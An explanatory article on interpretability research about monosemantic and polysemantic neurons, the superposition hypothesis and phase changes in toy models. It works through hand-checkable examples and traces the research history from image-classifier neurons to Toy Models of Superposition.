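# Monosemantic neurons, superposition, and the phase-change account of when single neurons can be read

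## Neurons, features and what it means to read one neuron at a time

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights in those layers, and nobody specifies what each part should do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts do by examining the network's internals. Their simplest method is to pick a single unit of the network, called a neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most, and look for what those inputs have in common.

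Reading one neuron at a time works well for monosemantic neurons, which respond to one recognisable property of the input, but poorly for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated properties. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) shows one of each from language models, a neuron that is active on French text and a neuron that is active on six unrelated short strings of words. The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form and demonstrated the effect in very small networks.

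### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. One common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. If the three neurons in a layer have activations 0, 3 and 1 on some input, the layer's activation vector is (0, 3, 1). This vector is a point in a space with one axis, or dimension, per neuron.

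Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. The stream at any depth therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have written, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately, and in the classic design they compute

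W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where h is the residual-stream vector. The matrix W₁ turns h into a longer list of numbers, the nonlinear function σ acts on each of those numbers alone, and W₂ brings the result back to the width of the stream. A transformer's neurons, in the sense used from here on, are the entries of the longer list after σ has acted.

### Features, directions and decoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out properties that a network represents but people don't yet understand. The third, which they tentatively adopted, counts properties that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a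 sufficiently large network. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. The choice of definition also affects claims about neurons, because calling a neuron monosemantic presupposes a view about what counts as one property.

The usual working assumption is that each feature has a direction: a vector that the network adds to its activations when the feature is present, scaled by the feature's value. Take the vector (0, 3, 1) again. Suppose that the direction for "French" is (0, 1, 0) and the direction for "inside quotation marks" is (0, 0, 1). Then the vector breaks up as

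(0, 3, 1) = 3 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1),

so French is present with value 3 and quotation with value 1. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation, since some representations do not fit it.

A decoder is any function that recovers the feature values from the activations. The simplest decoder takes the inner product of the activation vector and the feature direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For French this gives 0×0 + 3×1 + 1×0 = 3, the correct value. Because the French direction runs exactly along the second neuron's axis, the second neuron's activation is already the feature's value, and the other activations aren't needed. We can read a network one neuron at a time when its features line up with single neurons in this way.

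### Why features might line up with neurons

The linear picture does not require a feature direction to run along an axis, and in some parts of a network there is no reason to expect it to. Elhage and colleagues give a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If we apply an arbitrary invertible linear map to every embedding and undo it in the weights that take them as input, the model behaves identically even though its axes are completely different. The original axes therefore cannot have been special.

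The argument fails wherever a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (2.83, 1.41). The ReLU leaves this unchanged because both entries are positive, and rotating back returns (3, −1). The results differ, so we can't rotate an MLP layer's activations arbitrarily and compensate elsewhere. Researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis because the architecture treats them differently from other directions. Such a basis also gives training an incentive to align features with the axes, because a neuron can clip or threshold one feature without disturbing another only if the two are on different neurons.

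For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looks for features in MLP activations. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and the paper gives no reason to expect features to follow its axes, apart from quirks of the training algorithm. Those quirks may matter. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the axes of hidden representations across language models, before and after random rotations that preserve every distance between points. The average correlation between matched axes of different models was 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after. The gap was small, but the correlation was higher before rotation in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes still fell well short of the best rotation the researchers found.

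A privileged basis encourages features to align with its axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. As de Varda and colleagues point out, an axis can be more meaningful than a random direction and still respond to several things.

### Superposition: three directions in a plane

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than m features in that space must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some decoder can recover each feature to within a stated error, so that not every set of overlapping vectors counts as superposition.

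The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand, with three features and two dimensions. Place three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

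The overlap of w₁ and w₂ is 1×(−0.5) + 0×0.87 = −1/2. The overlap of w₂ and w₃ is 0.25 − 0.75 = −1/2, and the overlap of w₁ and w₃ is also −1/2. The coherence of a set of directions is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, which is 1/2 here.

If the decoder takes the inner product of the activations with each direction and then applies a ReLU, the result depends on which features are active together.

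| True feature values | Activation vector | Inner products | Decoded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active at value 1, the overlaps produce false readings of −0.5 on the other two, which the ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is exact. When two features are active at value 1, each reading is 1 plus −0.5 from the other feature, so both come out at half strength. This error, caused by overlap with other active features, is called interference. If the first feature instead has value 2, its interference cancels the second feature's reading. If all three features are equally active, the activation vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the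 two inputs apart.

The errors in the middle rows come partly from the decoder. Three directions at 120 degrees divide the plane into three wedges. If at most two features are active and their values are never negative, the wedge containing the activation vector identifies them, and simple algebra recovers both values exactly. Whether these directions cause errors therefore depends on both the decoder and the inputs.

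Overlap and interference are therefore different quantities. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, write the average interaction between two features as the product of three factors: their overlap, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their values on those inputs. If two features have an overlap of −1/2 and are both active on one input in a hundred, with an average product of 1 on those inputs, their average interaction is −0.005. If they are never active together, it is zero. Interference can also be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in a passage, and found that the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helped the network reconstruct both, because the words tend to occur together.

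Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so superposition causes far less interference than a two-dimensional example suggests. The number of exactly perpendicular directions grows linearly with the number of dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially. Elhage and colleagues combine this with sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. Small overlaps between rarely active features cause little interference, so a layer can represent many more features.

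### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition among neurons makes some polysemanticity unavoidable. Every feature direction involves at least one neuron, so when there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. Other neurons can still respond to only one. In a layer of three neurons, for example, one feature can have its own neuron while three others share the remaining two, with their directions 120 degrees apart.

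The reverse inference, from mixed neurons to superposition, is invalid, and a rotation is enough to show it. Take two neurons and two features, French with value 3 and quotation with value 1, each on its own axis. The activations are (3, 1), and both neurons are monosemantic. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activations become about (1.41, 2.83), and each neuron now depends on both features. Yet the overlap of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, exactly as before, and inner products still return 3 and 1 without error. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that a definition of superposition has to refer to feature directions: a rotation changes what every neuron responds to and leaves every overlap untouched. (The example needs activations that can go below zero. Two perpendicular directions without negative entries can never share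 a neuron.)

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* after noticing that many researchers and grantmakers treated the two as the same thing. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, in Chan's account, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The post collects several other causes:

- **Imperfect training.** A network may settle on a good solution that happens to mix features. If two features are sparse, inputs that contain both are rare, so training exerts little pressure to pull them apart. Chan considers this one of the likeliest alternatives to superposition.
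- **Correlated features.** If two properties usually occur together, the network may represent a blend of them with one neuron.
- **Computations that need a mixture.** A network can multiply x by y by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and taking a difference, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Its neurons then respond to both x and y, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is short of room.
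- **Nonlinear representations.** In one image model, merely scaling the activations of a layer could change the label from "cougar" to "fire screen". That is hard to square with a picture in which scaling only makes the same features stronger.
- **Codes without features.** A network could in principle memorise data much as a lookup table does, by extracting individual bits from a number. Chan doubts that ordinary training finds such solutions, because the known constructions need extremely large or small weights.

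Chan had no demonstration of any of these in a real model, and expected superposition to account for a substantial fraction of observed mixed neurons. Correlation and necessary mixing do not explain language-model neurons that respond to things with no plausible connection. But Shi and colleagues reviewed the literature in September 2026 and found no measurement of how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

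The cause determines which remedy can work. If the features are perpendicular but not aligned with the axes, some rotation of the activations gives each feature its own axis, and the problem is to find that rotation. If there are more features than dimensions, no such rotation exists. Chan warns that methods advertised as solutions to superposition often solve only the first, easier case.

### Phase changes, and three separate questions

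A phase change is an abrupt switch in the best or learned solution as some condition varies smoothly, much as water that cools gradually freezes at a particular temperature. Elhage and colleagues use the term in this loose sense, not in the stricter sense from physics, which involves a system of infinite size. The switch usually happens where the loss curves of two solutions cross. Suppose that a network can store a feature in either of two ways, one with a constant loss of 0.2 and the other with a loss equal to p, the probability that the feature is active. The second way is better when p is below 0.2, and the first is better when p is above 0.2. The lowest attainable loss has a kink at the crossing but no jump, while the arrangement that achieves it changes completely. Elhage and colleagues reported such a switch in their toy model, where a feature moves into or out of superposition as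 its rarity and importance vary.

That finding is about storage, and it bears on only one of three questions that are easy to run together.

Whether a network puts features in superposition depends on the feature directions and on whether a decoder can recover the feature values. The answer is the same in every coordinate system.

A neuron is readable if one feature direction runs along its axis and the others are perpendicular to it, so readability depends on the coordinate system. This condition can fail without superposition, as it does for the rotated pair, and it holds for a dedicated neuron even in a layer where other features are in superposition.

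We can measure how hard a network is to explain by, for example, the number of units the explanation requires or the accuracy the network loses when the explanation replaces its activations. The rotated pair can't be read neuron by neuron, but it is easy to explain because a single rotation makes it readable. For features in superposition, the standard tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, though this method has its own drawbacks.

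One conjecture linking these three ideas is that interpretation becomes sharply harder once the overlap between features passes some threshold. This needs testing, because the same overlap can come with very different decoding errors. The three directions in the plane have a coherence of 1/2 in every row of the table, but the decoding error ranges from zero to the loss of all three features.

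## 2016 to 2021: mixed neurons in image models and the first superposition hypothesis

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued in *Distributed Representations* that a concept need not have a unit of its own. They compared local representations, in which each entity has one unit, with distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. The same effect is harmful between unrelated items, where they called it interference. Perpendicular patterns would prevent interference but would also remove the useful generalisation.

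Paul Smolensky wrote a chapter on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such networks for *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he pointed out that training never specifies values for hidden units, since they are neither inputs nor outputs. Nothing in training therefore forces a hidden unit to match a human concept. Distributed representation is a weaker idea than superposition, though, because features can be spread over several neurons without overlapping.

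### Word vectors as sums of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found something closer to superposition in word embeddings. A standard embedding gives each word a single vector, even a word like "tie", which can mean an item of clothing or a drawn match. They proposed that this vector is a weighted sum:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie as clothing) + α₂ v(tie as drawn match) + …

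Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. The derivation assumes that every passage has a topic, which makes some words more likely than others. Under this assumption, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear function of the average vector of the passages around it. Suppose "tie" means clothing in three quarters of its passages and a drawn match in the rest. The overall average is then 3/4 of the clothing average plus 1/4 of the match average. Because the function is linear, the vector for "tie" combines the vectors for the two senses in about the same proportions.

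To test the formula, they merged random pairs of words into invented words with two known senses, then trained vectors for the invented words. With 10 merged pairs, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

Recovering the senses of a real word is harder, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. The researchers therefore looked for one set of directions that could serve all words, with at most five directions per word. About 2,000 directions worked best in a space of 300 dimensions. For "tie", the method returned directions close to words for clothing, league seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera direction was a mistake, and the researchers said such mistakes were common in the last direction or two.

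Two thousand directions cannot all be perpendicular in 300 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cite this work as the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, so the work did not concern neurons. The weights also describe how often a word has each sense across a whole corpus, not which sense it has in a particular sentence.

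### What makes a neuron fire

Research on single neurons developed separately, mostly in image classifiers. These classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply copies of each unit, with the same weights, at every position in the image. Researchers usually treat all the copies as one neuron. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, explained the appeal of readable neurons by comparing a network to a computer program whose variables have lost their definitions. The weights determine how the variables combine, but they mean little until we know what the variables stand for.

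The main tool was feature visualisation. It starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase it. Without constraints, the result is usually a fine-grained pattern unlike any photograph, so researchers add penalties or random shifts that favour natural-looking images. The method complements a search through real photographs because a photograph that activates a neuron may contain many things that have no effect on it, whereas the optimisation adds only what raises the activation.

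Some neurons were broad but still readable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) described one whose nine most activating images all showed human faces. It also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion, so "face" was a good description.

A single optimised image may show only one kind of input that a neuron responds to, or blend several. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) addressed this problem in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, using a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each neuron, they sorted the relevant photographs into clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and started a separate optimisation from each average. For the "grocery store" output neuron, this gave distinct images of rows of produce and of a shop front.

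Hidden neurons in the later layers were harder to interpret. The image generated for one neuron looked like a scuba diver combined with a turtle. The 15 photographs that activated it most included divers and turtles, but also whales and sharks, so the neuron may have detected "something underwater". Nguyen and colleagues suggested that their clusters might have mixed different kinds of photograph, or that the neuron might be a true amalgam that helped to classify many kinds of image. They tried two other visualisation methods, but neither showed which explanation was right.

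### Curves, cats and cars in InceptionV1

The best-known examples come from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a classifier that Google researchers trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The visualisations suggested an orderly progression through its layers, which Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017) described as edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects.

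In the article that the post introduced, also called *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimised several images at once and penalised similarity between them. For many neurons this produced variations on one idea, such as different kinds of ball, but for unit 55 of the layer mixed4e it produced cats, foxes and cars. They took this as a sign that neurons might not be the right units for understanding networks.

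The right units of analysis were not obvious. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether neurons were any more meaningful than random directions in a layer's activations. In the experience of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They said they had almost no idea how to find meaningful directions.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made a much stronger case for readable neurons. Their main example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. They gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

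1. Feature visualisation produces curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a detector strongly contain curves at the expected orientation.
3. Artificial images of curves activate it as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. If we gradually rotate a photograph, one detector falls silent and the detector for the next orientation takes over.
5. The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves. They are positive for simpler curve detectors placed along the curve and negative for those with the opposite orientation.
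6. The neurons that use its output detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. When the authors set all the weights by hand to detect curves, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

These arguments could not rule out that the neuron also responds to some rare second stimulus, as the authors acknowledged. But several concern the weights, which makes them much stronger evidence than a list of the photographs that activate the neuron most.

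The article also returned to unit 55, which it described as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The visualisations showed whole cat faces with eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. This counted against the explanation that the neuron responds to something cats and cars share, such as the similar look of cat eyes and headlights. Olah and colleagues called neurons of this kind polysemantic. They did not apply the term to a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, since its inputs vary but are all dog heads. That neuron's weights show separate pathways for the two directions, which inhibit each other before they join.

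Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and we cannot consider any of them separately.

### A car feature among dog neurons

*Zoom In* proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons based on a circuit, which is a small group of features and the weights that connect them. The circuit begins in the layer before mixed4c, where some neurons detect wheels and others detect windows. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by combining these features, with weights that favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Its output then goes to a number of neurons in the next layer that mostly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than to another dedicated car neuron.

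Olah and colleagues called this superposition. In their account, spreading the car feature over existing neurons means the model doesn't need a dedicated car neuron, and later layers can still recover the dog features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They supported this with the point about almost perpendicular directions that Elhage and colleagues later used.

An invented example shows how the scheme could work. Suppose four neurons each detect a different breed of dog, and a car activates all four at half strength. The layer represents five features in four dimensions, and the car direction overlaps each dog direction by 1/2. A later layer could detect cars by adding the four activations, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. It could detect the first breed by subtracting the other three activations from the first and applying a ReLU.

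| Input | Activations of the four neurons | Car reading | First-breed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First breed | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Second breed | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| First breed and car | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |

The dog and car readings are both correct when the image contains only a dog or only a car. When a dog and a car appear together, the car reading doubles and the dog reading disappears. This error might have little effect on a network's overall performance if such images were rare enough.

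The authors presented one circuit of this kind. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports never having seen another and now calls the original interpretation a misreading.

The circuit gave evidence about how mixed neurons arise. The network already had a dedicated car neuron and mixed cars with dogs only in a later layer, so an inability to separate the two does not explain the mixing. For this reason the authors called polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate".

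*Zoom In* did not provide enough evidence to conclude that this was superposition. In the invented example, the car feature is useful because a later layer recovers it. *Zoom In* stated that later layers could separate the features but did not trace any neuron that did so, so the weights from the car neuron to the dog neurons might have served some purpose other than storage, or none. It also did not count the features in the layer, so it could not show that there were more features than neurons. One circuit also cannot show how common the arrangement is, in InceptionV1 or elsewhere. *Zoom In* labelled its three main claims speculative. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no earlier work that unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network.

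### Neurons that join related concepts

The next major study found mixtures that looked less arbitrary. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) concentrated on the image-processing part of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. One neuron there responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, compared it to a human neuron that responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

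The researchers classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share ran from 64% to 88%. The figures cover one layer and depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as one concept.

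That judgement can change with the strength of the activation. The team hand-labelled about 650 images that activated one neuron to different degrees. Among the images with the strongest activations, more than 90% related to Donald Trump. Weaker activations included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would therefore call this a Trump neuron, though the weaker ones might suggest a neuron for his political circle. Goh and colleagues thought of such neurons as topics, which cover things that often come up together. They also found that CLIP represented most of the people it could recognise with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each person.

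Some of the polysemantic neurons responded to concepts that seem to overlap in one superficial respect, such as spelling, but are otherwise unrelated. Goh and colleagues called these neurons conjoined. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Photographs of Philadelphia and the Philippines may have nothing in common, but both names begin with "Phil".

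This suggested a different origin for mixed neurons. If a network combines features only to save space, it can pair any two that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs. In a conjoined neuron, the network seems to have combined concepts because they resemble each other. Goh and colleagues suggested that the link might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the two words apart, or that some cases might still be hard to distinguish. They also thought that conjoined concepts might be more efficient to pack together, which would make them a form of superposition. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, because there are many ways in which any two concepts might happen to overlap.

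## 2022: a toy model in which features enter superposition abruptly

*Zoom In* could not show that InceptionV1 stored more features than it had neurons, because nobody had a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up their own features. They generated lists of random numbers, called each number a feature, and trained very small networks to pass the lists through a narrow layer and then rebuild them. Because they knew the features and their directions exactly, they could count how many features the layer held and measure how much those features overlapped.

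### The model, the data and the loss

The input x is a list of n feature values. The network multiplies it by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers, then uses the same matrix, transposed, to rebuild n values:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Each entry of Wᵀh is the inner product of h with one feature direction, so the model uses the earlier decoder for three directions in a plane, with a bias b added. When the network doesn't store a feature, a positive bias lets it output the feature's average value, which is the best constant guess. A negative bias can remove small false readings that overlap causes in stored features.

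Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It is easier to work with p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active. The loss adds up the squared errors, each weighted by the importance Iᵢ of the feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

An error on a feature of importance 0.1 therefore costs a tenth as much as the same error on a feature of importance 1.

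These choices imitate three conditions that Elhage and colleagues expected in real data. Most features are rare (most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King), useful features outnumber neurons, and some features matter more than others.

### Without the ReLU, only the most important features survive

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the network, without the ReLU. In one experiment they used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. At every sparsity, the linear network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when all the features were always active, but it stored more than five as the features became sparser. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones overlapped only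 at higher sparsity.

An approximate formula for the linear network's loss, adapted from earlier work on linear networks, shows why it never uses superposition:

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum penalizes failing to store features, and the second penalizes interference. For two features of importance 1 in a single dimension, storing one and dropping the other gives a total of 1 + 0 = 1. Storing both, in opposite directions, gives 0 + 2 = 2. Shrinking both weights can reduce the second total to 1 at best, so sharing the dimension never gives a lower total than dropping a feature.

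The ReLU changes the interference term by removing negative false readings, as it did for the three directions in the plane. Negative overlap then causes no error unless both features are active. Rare features are seldom active together, so the network can store extra features with little error.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension, can be worked out by hand. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance r ≤ 1. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other. There are two obvious ways to store them.

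The first is to keep the more important feature and drop the other. With W = (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature perfectly and always outputs the mean of the second, which is p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of the second feature. Its mean square is p/3, because a uniform value between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3, and subtracting (p/2)² gives a loss of

r(p/3 − p²/4).

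The second is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If the values are 0.7 and 0.3, then h = 0.4 and the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each output misses by 0.3. The error on each feature is always the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two independent uniform values has a mean square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

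(1 + r)p²/6.

| p | Keep one, r = 1 | Share, r = 1 | Keep one, r = 0.1 | Share, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.030 | 0.0078 | 0.0165 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.0104 | 0.0458 |
| 0.7 | 0.111 | 0.163 | 0.0111 | 0.0898 |

Sharing has the lower loss when p is below

4r/(2 + 5r),

which is about 0.57 for r = 1 and 0.16 for r = 0.1. An unimportant feature has to be rarer before it is worth storing, because storing it damages the important one whenever both are active.

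These formulas come from a hand calculation for two fixed codes, and Elhage and colleagues did not publish them. A trained network can also adjust the sizes of its weights and biases. The exact threshold depends on the setup. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which an active feature always has the value 1 and the network outputs zero for a dropped feature. With equal importances, sharing is then better when p is below 1/2. If the network outputs the dropped feature's mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3.

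The overlap between the two directions in the shared code is −1 for every value of p. For equally important features, this code is much better than the alternative at p = 0.1 and worse at p = 0.7. The threshold is therefore a level of feature rarity, which depends on the features' importances. Overlap jumps when the network changes codes, but it doesn't cause the change.

### Why the switch is abrupt

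Suppose that r = 1 and p falls gradually from 0.7 to 0.5. Both losses change smoothly, and they are equal, at about 0.109, when p = 4/7. The best code switches at that point from (1, 0) to (1, −1), so the second feature's weight jumps from 0 to −1. The lowest attainable loss has the kink described earlier, with a slope of 0.38 just below p = 4/7 and 0.05 just above it. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order transition.

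The calculation allows only two codes, so it would give an abrupt switch even if a network free to use intermediate weights would move smoothly from one to the other. Evidence that the change is abrupt has to come from networks whose weights are unrestricted, or from an exact solution over all possible weights.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability of a feature being active from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured a chart to show what happened to the second feature, and called it a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

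In two of the diagram's three regions, the features are common and the network gives the whole dimension to the more important one. In the third, the features are rare enough that they share the dimension, stored in opposite directions. A second diagram, calculated from the losses of the three codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), has the same regions. The hand calculation also gives this shape. Its sharing region is tallest where the features are equally important, reaching p = 0.57, and shrinks to p = 0.16 when either feature is ten times as important as the other.

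*Toy Models of Superposition* repeated the experiment with three features in two dimensions. The network has four natural ways to encode them: it can drop the third feature, drop one of the others, pair the third with one of the others in opposite directions, or pair the other two and give the third its own dimension. The diagrams again had distinct regions, but the calculated one left out the triangle, in which all three features share the plane.

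Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. His solution partly confirmed the picture. Some of its minima resembled the codes on the short list, but between two of them the best weights changed smoothly with sparsity, which explained why the trained diagram was blurry near the point where its three regions met. McGrath also found a fourth arrangement, which appears when both features are common and important. Both weights are then about 0.71 with the same sign, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. The switch between this arrangement and the one that gives the features opposite directions appeared abrupt.

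For equally important features, the averaging code has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as keeping one feature and using a bias to output the other's mean. Without a bias, keeping one feature gives a loss of p/3, so averaging is better.

So even in the smallest case, some boundaries are abrupt and at least one is not. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the phase diagrams for the same set of comments and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

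### Fractions of a dimension

With more features, "in superposition" covers many different arrangements. To tell them apart, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator measures how many features share its direction. A dropped feature has dimensionality 0, and a feature perpendicular to all the others has dimensionality 1. In the triangle of unit vectors, each feature overlaps the other two by −1/2, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

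| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlap with the others | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 (twice) | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 (three times) | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 |

In every row, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. Later papers call a feature's dimensionality its capacity, and Shi and colleagues show that the two are the same by rearranging the formula.

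Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. Dimensionality could have taken any value between 0 and 1, but it clustered at the fractions in the table and at 3/8, which corresponds to a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Larger shapes were often combinations of smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. For instance, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an opposite pair, with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, rather than a single shape in which each had 3/5. Features in perpendicular subspaces don't interfere with one another.

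The clearest demonstration of an abrupt switch began with five features, each active 5% of the time, which form a regular pentagon in the plane. The researchers then made one feature rarer. At first the pentagon bent smoothly, with the other four features moving into the space the rarer one had occupied. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the fifth feature. On either side of the switch, training often got stuck in the worse arrangement. This made the experiment harder to run, but it also let the researchers plot the loss of each shape separately and see the two curves cross. Both arrangements came from training, so the jump isn't an artifact of comparing only a few arrangements chosen in advance.

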